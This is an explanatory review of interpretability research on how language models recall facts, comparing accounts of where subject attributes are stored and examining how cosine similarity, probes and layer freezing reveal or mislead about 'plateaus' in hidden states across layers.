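# Hidden-state plateaus across the middle layers of language models, and where factual information is stored

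## Subject states, middle layers and four accounts of where facts are stored

A hidden-state plateau is a run of consecutive layers in a language model over which the internal vector for a word stays the same in some respect. The idea comes up in research on factual recall, a model's ability to complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must supply it from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) use this example throughout *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. In the two models they tested, the vector at the person's name usually becomes good enough to produce the answer within the first quarter or so of the layers, and the model can keep using that vector unchanged in later layers.

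Whether the remaining layers contribute to the fact, and how, bears on the older question of where a model stores its facts. The answer matters in practice because anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact by editing weights has to choose which weights to edit. Researchers usually split a fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German), and they disagree mostly about what happens at the subject.

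### From the prompt to the answer

GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models are decoder-only transformers, which are networks that predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name can take several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Qwen3 8B has 36 and GPT-2 XL has 48. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

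Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens so far. Many heads do this in parallel, each with its own small set of learned weights. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of the two matrices as a lookup table, in which the first detects a pattern and the second outputs whatever training associated with it.

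Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell+1)} + m_i^{(\ell+1)}$$

$$a_i^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{Attn}\big(N(h_1^{(\ell)}), \dots, N(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$$m_i^{(\ell+1)} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,N(h_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell+1)})\big)$$

where $a$ is the attention output, $m$ the MLP output, $\sigma$ the nonlinear function and $N$ a normalisation that brings a vector to a standard size before either part reads it. (Some models differ in detail. In GPT-J the MLP reads the state as it was before attention added to it.)

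The first term on the right of this rule is the old state, so each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum at one token position is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 wrote there remains at layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it, so no separate mechanism is needed to preserve a fact. Normalisation makes the direction of a state matter more than its length. As the sum grows longer, an addition of fixed size turns it by a smaller angle, so the vector can appear to plateau while layers are still writing to it.

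The state at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The state at "Angela" therefore can't draw on "Merkel", and of the name's tokens, only the last can combine information from the whole name. This is why most studies examine the state at the last subject token. In the Merkel prompt, the relation comes before the name, so the state at the name may already reflect that the question is about a mother tongue. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", an example from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), the subject comes first, so its state can't draw on the relation. If that state includes the country at all, the model added it without using the relation, presumably along with much else about the Colosseum.

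The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, "is". It multiplies the final layer's hidden state at that token by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "German" should score highest. Information about Merkel can reach "is" only through attention, and the layers in which this happens are the handoff.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised description of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs there merge the two names into one person, then add what the weights associate with him, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head moves this information to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". Accounts differ on whether the associated facts enter the subject's state in the middle step and, if so, in which layers.

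### Three senses of "plateau"

"Plateau" is not a settled term in this literature, and it can stand for three different findings.

A *geometric plateau* is a range of layers over which the subject's vector keeps nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two states, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the states at "Merkel" after layers 10 and 20 had a cosine of 0.99, that would be a geometric plateau.

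A *decoding plateau* is a range of layers over which a decoder reads the same information equally well. For example, a small classifier might predict people's native languages from the hidden states at their names with 80 per cent accuracy at both layer 10 and layer 20. The result depends on what information the decoder looks for. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes decoders that try to recover the tokens of the name itself, and their accuracy drops sharply at the last subject token. The paper likens this drop to the build-up of attributes at the same position, where a vector can lose information about the name's tokens while it gains facts about the subject.

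A *functional plateau* is a range of layers whose updates to the subject's state can be discarded without changing the answer. The test is to freeze the state by copying it from one layer into all later layers, which discards any later updates. In Hochman and colleagues' illustration for the Merkel prompt, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the state can be frozen with the model still answering "German".

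A geometric plateau can occur without a decoding or functional plateau, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a state has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new states is $100/\sqrt{100^2+10^2}$, or about 0.995, which is a geometric plateau. Yet if the added vector points in the direction that represents German, a decoder goes from detecting nothing to detecting a clear signal, and the answer may depend entirely on that small addition. Now suppose the layer instead adds a vector of length 100, again at right angles, in a direction unrelated to languages. The cosine falls to 0.71, so there is no geometric plateau, but the decoder still ranks the languages as before, and removing the whole update may well leave the answer unchanged.

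The decoding and functional senses also don't imply each other. "German" might be readable from layer 5 onward, but in a form that the heads at the handoff cannot use until layer 12 has rewritten it. Decoding would then be flat from layer 5, while freezing the state at layer 5 would lose the answer. Decoding can also keep changing during a functional plateau. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the share of subject-related words among the tokens a subject's state most strongly suggests kept rising with depth. This is compatible with a functional plateau, because a layer that adds Merkel's party and birthplace adds nothing needed to answer a question about her mother tongue. A functional plateau is therefore always specific to a question, since the same state may be complete for one relation but not another.

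*Plateau* has two other meanings that do not apply below. It can mean a period of training in which performance stays flat. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), the attention circuits for recall form during such a period. It can also describe an output that barely changes while an experimenter interpolates one activation towards another, which is close to the "stable regions" that *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work.

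### Four accounts of where the facts sit

The *mid-layer account* places facts in the MLPs of the middle layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) state it most clearly in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, as the "localized factual association hypothesis". They arrived at it by scrambling the subject and testing which single hidden states, when restored, bring back the answer. On their hypothesis, each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate across layers at the last subject token, and attention in high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

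If this is right, the subject's state should keep gaining attributes throughout the middle layers, and freezing it before those layers should stop the model from producing the answer. "Middle" is used loosely here, since the strongest effect that Meng and colleagues found at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL was at layer 15 of 48, less than a third of the way up. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) finds the mid-layer MLP peak only when a model recalls an exact fact, not when it guesses or relies on a heuristic. In Qwen-based models, however, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the last subject token.

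The *early-lookup account* also places the lookup at the subject, but in earlier layers. The first several layers load the subject's attributes into the hidden state, a process known as enrichment, and the state then holds them until attention reads it. Geva and colleagues lend this some support, since they found that the early MLPs were the main source of enrichment. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarises a worked case with athletes: heads in the first layers assemble the name on its last token, and the MLPs after them turn the name into a representation from which later heads can easily extract the sport. The account predicts that readable attributes rise steeply in the early layers and then level off, with a functional plateau beginning at about the same layer. It does not require a geometric plateau, because the vector may keep turning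 for other reasons.

In at least one related design, the information stays at the subject's position for most of the network. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the subject's states has a strong effect through roughly layer 24, and the blank position takes over only in layers 25 to 28. This doesn't show that the attribute was present in the subject's states from the start, because a restored subject state still passes through all the later layers, and any of them could look up the attribute.

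On the *identity account*, what settles early is mainly who or what the subject is, and components at later positions supply the attribute. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes how, when a model recalls a capital, the argument (Poland, say) appears first at the last token and an update then turns it into the result (Warsaw). *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that two attention heads carry the country's name to the final position, where the country becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The two steps are not fully separate, since correct capitals already appear among the top tokens of a head that is supposed to pass on the country. For multilingual decoder-only models, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that MLPs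 play a prominent role in extracting the answer, which also fits the attribute being supplied late.

The identity account and the early-lookup account both predict an early functional plateau, but the identity account expects a decoder to find a stable identity at the subject and little else that the model uses. This identity cannot be the spelled-out name, because the name's tokens fade quickly and Hochman and colleagues could reconstruct the full name from the subject's state in only a small minority of cases. It would have to be more like an index entry, distinct for each subject but not readable as text.

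The *redundancy account* holds that a fact is not stored in just one place. Hochman and colleagues argue for it because, for most of their prompts, a second, deeper set of layers can also produce the attribute when the usual set is disabled. Their position combines the claims that facts are distributed and that they are redundant. A fact is distributed if several layers each do part of the work and the model needs them all; it is redundant if more than one set of layers can do all of the work. Removing one layer should break a purely distributed fact but leave a redundant one intact. The account predicts that attributes build up in the subject's state over several steps, that the state can become sufficient early, and that later layers could still write the same attribute if needed. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether later layers do so in an undisturbed run; the deeper routes may be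 leftovers of training.

### Why an early functional plateau does not settle the matter

If an experimenter freezes Merkel's state after layer 5 of 32 and the model still answers "German", the answer did not need anything that layers 6 to 32 would have written into that state. This result would count against a strong form of the mid-layer account, on which the middle MLPs write the attribute at the subject and nothing else can. It would be compatible with weaker forms, on which the middle MLPs may hold second copies of facts that lower layers also hold. The middle MLPs could also contribute the fact at another position, because freezing discards only the updates to the subject's state. For example, the MLP of layer 15 still processes the token "is" with all its weights in place, so a fact in those weights could enter the computation there.

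The same experiment does not distinguish early lookup from identity, because both produce the same output and the same early functional plateau. The frozen vector may contain "German", which attention then copies to the end of the prompt, or it may contain only something that amounts to "this is Angela Merkel", which later components convert into "German".

The attention heads that carry attributes from the subject give only limited evidence of where facts are stored. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found heads that extract a subject's attributes whatever the question is. For example, a prompt about Michael Jordan's country still activates a head that promotes "basketball". This suggests that the subject's state already contained "basketball", but a head could also map the subject to the attribute through its own weights. Geva and colleagues found that for roughly a third of the extractions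 they examined, some head's weights link the subject's tokens directly to the attribute.

Both accounts may also be true of a single answer. Chughtai and colleagues describe the final score as a sum in which some heads contribute attributes of the subject, while other heads and MLPs raise the score of every answer of the right type (all countries, for instance). On this view, the correct token wins because it receives both contributions, even where neither would be enough alone. Distinguishing early lookup from identity therefore requires evidence of what the vector contains and which later components the answer depends on, as well as when the vector becomes sufficient.

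## Measuring how far the subject's vector moves between layers

The geometric plateau is the easiest of the three kinds to look for. An experimenter runs a prompt, saves the hidden state at "Merkel" after every layer, and compares the saved vectors. This requires no trained decoder and no change to the model. But there are few direct measurements of this kind on subject tokens. Most published numbers are averages over all the tokens of ordinary text or come from the final position of the prompt. Many also compare only neighbouring layers, which is weak evidence that a vector changes little over ten or twenty layers.

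### Cosine, angle and update size

Drop the token index from $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and write $\|h\|$ for a vector's length, or norm. The cosine similarity between two layers is

$$\cos(h^{(\ell)}, h^{(k)}) = \frac{h^{(\ell)} \cdot h^{(k)}}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|\,\|h^{(k)}\|}$$

Setting $k = \ell + 1$ gives the cosine similarity of adjacent layers. A geometric plateau from layer 10 to layer 20 requires a high cosine between every pair of layers in that range, including 10 and 20, and not just between adjacent layers.

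Cosines near 1 are easy to misjudge because the cosine changes slowly when angles are small. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees, 0.98 to 11.5 degrees and 0.95 to 18 degrees. Angular distance, the angle divided by 180 degrees, avoids this problem. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. The angle between the subject's vectors at two distant layers is at most the sum of the angles between adjacent layers from one to the other.

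A third measure is the size of a layer's update relative to the state it modifies:

$$r = \frac{\|h^{(\ell+1)} - h^{(\ell)}\|}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|}$$

How far an update turns the state depends on its direction as well as its size. If $c$ is the cosine between the update and the old state, then

$$\cos(h^{(\ell)}, h^{(\ell+1)}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

An update at right angles to the state ($c = 0$) with $r = 0.2$ gives a cosine of 0.98. An update along the state ($c = 1$) gives exactly 1 whatever its size, because it lengthens the vector without turning it. For $r$ below 1, the cosine can't fall below $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a small relative update can turn the vector only slightly. A large update can also leave the direction unchanged, as when the vector doubles in length.

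### How small steps add up

Suppose each of ten layers adds a vector 20 per cent as long as the current state, at right angles to that state and to everything earlier layers added. Each step multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1.04}$, so the cosine between adjacent states is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98. After ten steps the state is $1.04^5 \approx 1.22$ times as long as at the start. The final state is the unchanged starting vector plus additions at right angles to it, so the cosine between start and end is $1/1.22$, or 0.82.

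If all ten updates point in the same direction, at right angles to the starting vector, and each is 20 per cent of its length, the state after $n$ updates is $(1, 0.2n)$ in units of the starting length. The cosine between adjacent states rises from 0.98 to 0.999, because the vector gets longer and each update turns it less. The final state is $(1, 2)$, and its cosine with the start is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. Comparing only neighbouring layers would suggest that the vector is settling down, although the ten updates account for four fifths of the final state's squared length.

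At one extreme, updates that turn the state back and forth can return it to its original direction, and at the other, updates that keep turning it the same way in one plane add their angles in full.

| Ten updates, each 20% in size | Adjacent cosines | Cosine of start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the state alternately one way and back | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Each in a new direction | 0.98 | 0.82 |
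| All in one direction, at right angles to the start | 0.98 rising to 0.999 | 0.45 |
| Each turning the state further in the same plane | 0.98 | −0.39 |

If the cosine similarity between each pair of adjacent layers is 0.98, the vector can still end up pointing in its original direction or turn by more than a right angle overall.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three sets of logic problems and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They found similarities above 95 per cent between adjacent layers among some later layers (23 to 28 in one plot) and labelled such layers "idle", arguing that they add little new information. But a cosine of 0.95 allows an update about a third as long as the state, and six such updates in new directions would lower the cosine between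 the first and last states to $0.95^6$, or about 0.74. The measured values are above 0.95, so the real drift may well be smaller, but only a comparison of distant layers could show how large it is.

Their measurement also comes from the last position of the prompt, where the model has to turn the state into a prediction of the next token. The state at "Merkel" instead provides information that later tokens use, so there is no particular reason for the states at the two positions to settle at the same depth.

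### A token that stays still and tokens that drift

Shin, Oh and Oh (2025), in *OrthoRank*, compared distant layers. They mainly studied the sink token, an early token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little meaning. They ran Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset through Llama-2-13B, where the sink appears at layer 4, and Mistral-7B, where it appears at layer 2.

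From then on, the sink token's vector barely moves. In Mistral-7B, its vectors at any two later layers have a cosine similarity close to 1. In Llama-2-13B, the layers fall into groups, with similarities close to 1 within a group and near 0.8 between groups. Shin and colleagues link this geometric plateau, which spans most of the network, to a few fixed coordinates that take on very large values at the sink token, which the residual connection then passes from layer to layer.

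For contrast, they tracked the token at position 50. Its states in neighbouring layers were similar, but the differences accumulated, and by the final layer its cosine similarity with the state just after the sink layer was low. These comparisons use the normalised vectors that attention takes as input. In these two models, normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor that differs from layer to layer, so some of the drift may come from this rescaling rather than from what the layers added to the state.

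The other tokens also tend to drift towards the sink as depth increases. To test whether this matters for the model's output, Shin and colleagues let one layer at a time update only a third of the tokens. In every layer after the fourth except the last, updating the tokens closest to a right angle with the sink gave better text prediction than updating a random third or the opposite third. So a token's angle to the sink is some guide to how much the model's output depends on updating it, at least when ranking tokens within one layer.

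None of this was about subjects specifically, since position 50 in a Wikipedia article can hold any sort of token. But the sink is a problem for short prompts like the Merkel one. In an eight-token prompt, it makes up an eighth of any average over tokens and makes that average look more stable. If the model doesn't place a special marker before the text, a one-token subject that opens the prompt might itself be the sink. Its vector could then appear to stop changing for reasons unrelated to facts.

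### Growing norms and small late updates

If norms grow with depth and updates don't grow as fast, any angular measure will show little movement in late layers. An update at right angles to a state that turns it by 5.7 degrees would turn a state four times as long by only 1.4 degrees. The drop in movement is partly real, since attention and MLPs read the normalised state, where the update does make a smaller change. But a small angle doesn't show that the layer added little.

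According to the blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. The attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same rate, so updates mostly stay the same size relative to the hidden state, although the attention outputs grow more slowly from around layer 30. In some open models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm decreases over part of the depth.

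Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a different pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where the updates grow more slowly than the state. They explain that this is to be expected because normalisation gives every layer an input of standard size. At the start of training, all layers therefore produce outputs of about the same length, however long the running sum is. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but most training discourages this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

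Averaged over the tokens of ten GSM8K problems, the relative size of updates stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth as the drop. For much of the first half, they pointed partly against the current state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. After the middle, they pointed partly along it, which strengthens features already present. Both the drop in size and the change in direction raise the adjacent cosine, as the formula above implies. Csordás and colleagues note that if a layer erases or strengthens old features and writes new ones in the same update, the new ones don't show up in this cosine.

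The slowdown in Llama 3.1 70B comes halfway up the network, which is too late for the plateau that the early-lookup account predicts. It also appears in an average over every token of a maths problem. It could instead reflect a general shift in what late layers do.

*Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations* (2024) reports growing magnitudes in Baichuan-7B, Baichuan-33B and LLaMA-7B. It links this growth to high similarity between adjacent layers and to a levelling-off in the accuracy of probes, which are small classifiers trained on each layer's hidden states. The link to similarity follows from the geometry, but the link to probe accuracy is less certain. A probe can learn to pick out a small component of a long vector, so growth in length alone doesn't necessarily make its accuracy level off.

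### Similarity between unrelated states

Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares last-token states from different prompts within the same layer. Their average cosine is around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers.

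Each state can be treated as the sum of a part that all states share and an individual part at right angles to it. If unrelated states have a cosine of 0.8, the shared part makes up 80 per cent of the squared length. If a run of layers completely replaced the individual part of Merkel's state and left the shared part alone, the cosine between her states before and after would still be 0.8. A measured cosine of 0.9 would mean a cosine of only 0.5 between the two individual parts. If unrelated states had a cosine of 0.2 instead, the same measurement would mean a cosine of about 0.88 between the individual parts, which is much better evidence of stability.

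The baseline also depends on the prompts and on the layer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports similarities of about 0.9 between the last-token states of different prompts in the early layers of LLaMA-3-8B. The prompts follow shared templates, so these states differ little until information about the subject reaches the last token. By layer 25, similarity is about 0.2 for facts that the model recalls, but still about 0.5 for wrong answers where little information about the subject reached the last token.

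A fair comparison for a plateau at the subject would be the cosine similarity between Merkel's state after layer 10 and another politician's state after layer 20, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If that similarity is almost as high as the one between Merkel's own states after those two layers, the stability is common to names in general, or to that position in the prompt, and is little evidence of what the model stores about Merkel.

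Comparing vectors from different inputs at the same layer can also produce a plateau, which is easy to confuse with a vector that stops moving. Shao and colleagues compared the same question in two languages and found that the similarity of the final states rises, stays high through the middle layers and falls near the end. For different questions in one language, it falls and then rises. The high similarity in the first case suggests that the middle layers process the two versions alike, but both vectors could still turn a great deal between layers if they turn together.

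The same caution applies to the "spectral plateau" in *Capacity without Access* (ICML, 2026). The spectrum describes how the variation among many hidden states is spread over different directions. If a layer rotated every state by the same 90 degrees, the spectrum would not change, but the cosine between each vector and its value before the rotation could drop to zero. A flat spectrum over the middle layers is therefore no evidence that any one vector has stopped moving.

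The paper adds an explanation of why deeper layers can appear to stagnate. It finds that intermediate layers keep a varied set of features, but that these features project only weakly onto the directions that affect the model's output. When the experimenters added a path from the intermediate layers straight to the output stage, the resulting changes in behaviour fitted this explanation better than the alternative, that the layers had failed to encode anything new. If something similar holds at subject tokens, a state could keep gaining attributes with little visible effect on the prediction, which would be a functional plateau without a decoding plateau. However, the result concerns hidden states in general, and nobody has linked it to subjects.

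### Layers that partly undo each other

In the usual picture of enrichment, each layer adds attributes to what earlier layers wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a consequence of this picture by comparing the layers' updates. If layers build on one another, two updates to the same token should be at right angles (new content) or have a positive cosine (reinforcement).

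Over about 100,000 WikiText tokens, updates from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively related. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or the Phi models. It occurred mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, which is also where enrichment happens according to every account.

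A cosine of −0.2 is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where independent random vectors have cosines with a standard deviation of only 1/64 and even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Real layer outputs occupy fewer directions than random vectors do, so Patrawala and colleagues also used a baseline of pairs drawn independently from the two layers' actual outputs. Against that baseline, a typical reversal was about three standard deviations out. Training produces the effect, since OLMo 7B shows no consistent sign of it 5 per cent of the way through training and a visible one at 21 per cent. Intervening to strengthen one layer's contribution also strengthens the next layer's correction, roughly linearly.

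When consecutive updates partly cancel, adding up their sizes overstates how far the hidden state travels. If ten updates of length 1 each have a cosine of −0.2 with the one before, and all other pairs are at right angles, their sum is 20 per cent shorter than if all ten were at right angles, because the squared length falls from 10 to $10 - 2 \times 9 \times 0.2 = 6.4$. That reduction is noticeable, but partial cancellation on this scale couldn't produce a plateau unless the updates were already small.

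The amount of reversal also varies by token. In text that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, a newline averaged 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1, against 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation had more of these pairs than ordinary English words. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that tokens whose meaning depends on context need more correction. They didn't examine names separately, but the last token of a long name might also need heavy correction, since "nea" means little without the rest of "Pietro Mennea".

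### Small turns with large effects

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that many studies are wrong, both in principle and in practice, to infer that a layer matters little because it barely changes the direction of its input. They criticise a score equal to one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over all the tokens in a set of texts.

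They prove that for any dataset without repeated inputs and any score, however close to zero, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly and has a middle layer with exactly that score. This is the lowest score in the network, yet removing the layer makes every answer wrong. The layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, while the other layers get higher scores by making large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

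A constructed network proves only that the failure is possible, so they also removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten tasks. Removing layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low score, reduced accuracy by 66 per cent on average. Across the middle layers, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing layers that turn the state more therefore tended to reduce accuracy more, but only weakly.

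They also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This is a demanding test, because a miss by a single place counts as an error and a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time. But the score still gets the exact rank right hardly more often than chance. Counting only larger misrankings, they find that it fails in 53.6 per cent of cases.

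The importance of a layer also changed with the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cost about 41 per cent of accuracy on a set of maths problems and about 1 per cent on a set of programming tasks, whereas the cosine score hardly distinguished between tasks. The functional sense of "plateau" depends on the question in the same way, and an average angle can't capture that. (Taking out a whole layer removes its work at every position, so the case of layer 16 doesn't show that any subject's state needed that layer.)

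Averaging over tokens can hide movement in the subject's vector. In a twenty-token prompt, the mean cosine similarity between layers would be 0.99 if nineteen tokens' vectors didn't move at all and the last subject token's similarity fell to 0.8.

### The subject's own state

The closest thing to a direct measurement at subject tokens is in an appendix to Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. Morand and colleagues examine how the state at a name's last token forms in Phi-2, a model with 32 layers. They took this state at a chosen layer and computed its cosine with the states at other layers and with the separate outputs of each attention and MLP block. They show the result for one sentence, about the Portuguese footballer Joao Manuel Pinto, and describe it as representative. No single layer dominated the construction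 of the state.

They then set the output of one block at a time to zero and measured how similar the resulting state was to the original. Only zeroing the first layer's blocks made a difference. They conclude from both analyses that the model builds its representation of the entity smoothly and iteratively, with no clear point at which it is "completed". They suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, may have contributed to the development of redundant circuits in the model.

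This counts against a version of early lookup in which the subject's state reaches its final form abruptly at one layer. It is weaker evidence against a gradual levelling-off, because a vector can converge smoothly and still change very little over the last twenty layers. The knockouts also can't rule out that later blocks write facts. Phi-2 adds together the outputs of 64 blocks, so removing one should hardly change the direction of the sum, even if that block wrote the attribute. Morand and colleagues measured the effect on the state's direction and not on any answer, so their test has the weakness that Hinostroza and colleagues describe.

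Phi-2 may also be a poor guide to other models. Patrawala and colleagues found reversals between adjacent layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not in the Phi models they tested, so subject states could behave differently in those families. The evidence for early functional plateaus comes from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Hochman and colleagues identify the attribute-sufficient layer in these models by freezing the state, which doesn't require the vector to have stopped turning. Comparing the cosines between all pairs of layers at the last subject token in both models, with other subjects as a baseline, would show whether the vector stops turning. For now, the evidence for a geometric plateau at the subject comes mainly from averages over other tokens, and the one ordinary token that Shin and colleagues followed through the layers kept drifting.

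## Decoding what the subject's state contains at each layer

The angle between two states is a poor guide to their content, so other studies try to decode the states directly. An experimenter takes the hidden state at "Merkel" after each layer, passes it to a decoder, and plots how often the decoder gets her native language right. A flat stretch of this curve is a decoding plateau. The curve depends on the decoder as well as the state, because some decoders can only extract what is already in the vector, while others rerun much of the model and may retrieve the fact themselves.

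Most of the curves below date from 2023 and 2024 and come from older models (GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 2 and Vicuna), so the exact layers may differ in current models. Controls added in 2025 and 2026 change how some of these curves should be interpreted.

### Linear probes for places, dates and familiarity

A linear probe predicts a property from a hidden state $h$ by computing $w \cdot h + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. The experimenter trains the probe on some names and tests it on others, usually with a separate probe for each layer. The method relies on the property corresponding to a direction in the state, but a probe can also succeed by using anything else in the state that correlates with the property.

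Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models to predict the coordinates of places, the death years of historical figures and the release dates of songs, films and books from the state at the last token of each name. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60 per cent of the depth of Llama-2-70B, $R^2$ was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. (An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference, so the model seems to add the location to the state even when the prompt doesn't include that question.

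This plateau starts halfway up the network, whereas Hochman and colleagues could usually freeze the subject's state within the first quarter or so. The two results come from different models and facts, and exact coordinates can keep improving after a state is good enough to give the country. The average over nearly 40,000 places would also climb gradually if each place's location appeared abruptly, but at a different layer for each name.

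Some of the score may come from spelling, since a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the $R^2$ that simple inputs such as the text already give, and a ceiling, the best $R^2$ that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{probe} - R^2_{floor}}{R^2_{ceiling} - R^2_{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.9 would mean that the state contains 80 per cent of what the model could have added. Garg rechecked four well-known probing claims, including the geography one, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some held up, but the text largely explained others. Spelling could affect the curve's rise as well as its height. At the bottom of the network, the last token's state contains only the last piece of the name, so part of the early rise may come from attention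 gathering the other pieces rather than from the model looking up where the place is.

Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that if the state only represents which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country lies and assemble a passable map from that. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error more than doubled in Llama-2-70B, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to get the missing countries' relative positions right but not their absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

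Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a probe to predict what share of common questions about a subject the model will answer correctly, rather than to find a particular fact. The probe's input is the hidden state about three quarters of the way up the model, taken from a prompt containing only "This document describes" and the subject's name. Across several models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In Pythia 12B and LLaMA2 7B, the last three layers did about as well as the layers three quarters of the way up, and the first three did clearly worse.

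That fits a decoding plateau over the upper layers, but comparing a few groups of layers can't show where the plateau begins. The probe may also be detecting familiarity. A state could encode that Merkel appeared often in training without encoding her language or party, so the result is compatible with both the early-lookup account and the identity account.

### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a decoder out of the model's own later layers. Let $s$ be the subject's state after some layer and $o$ the last layer's state at the final position, from which the model predicts the answer. For a given relation, the rest of the network computes $o = F(s)$, which is a complicated function. Close to a known subject $s_0$, however, a straight-line approximation works:

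$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of $o$ for a small change in each coordinate of $s$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over eight example subjects and got one formula per relation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The factor $\beta$ (2.25 for GPT-J) corrects for slopes that come out too shallow. The formula was tested on new subjects for faithfulness, which is how often its first answer token matched the model's own. The method assumes that the later layers treat all subjects of a relation in roughly the same linear way.

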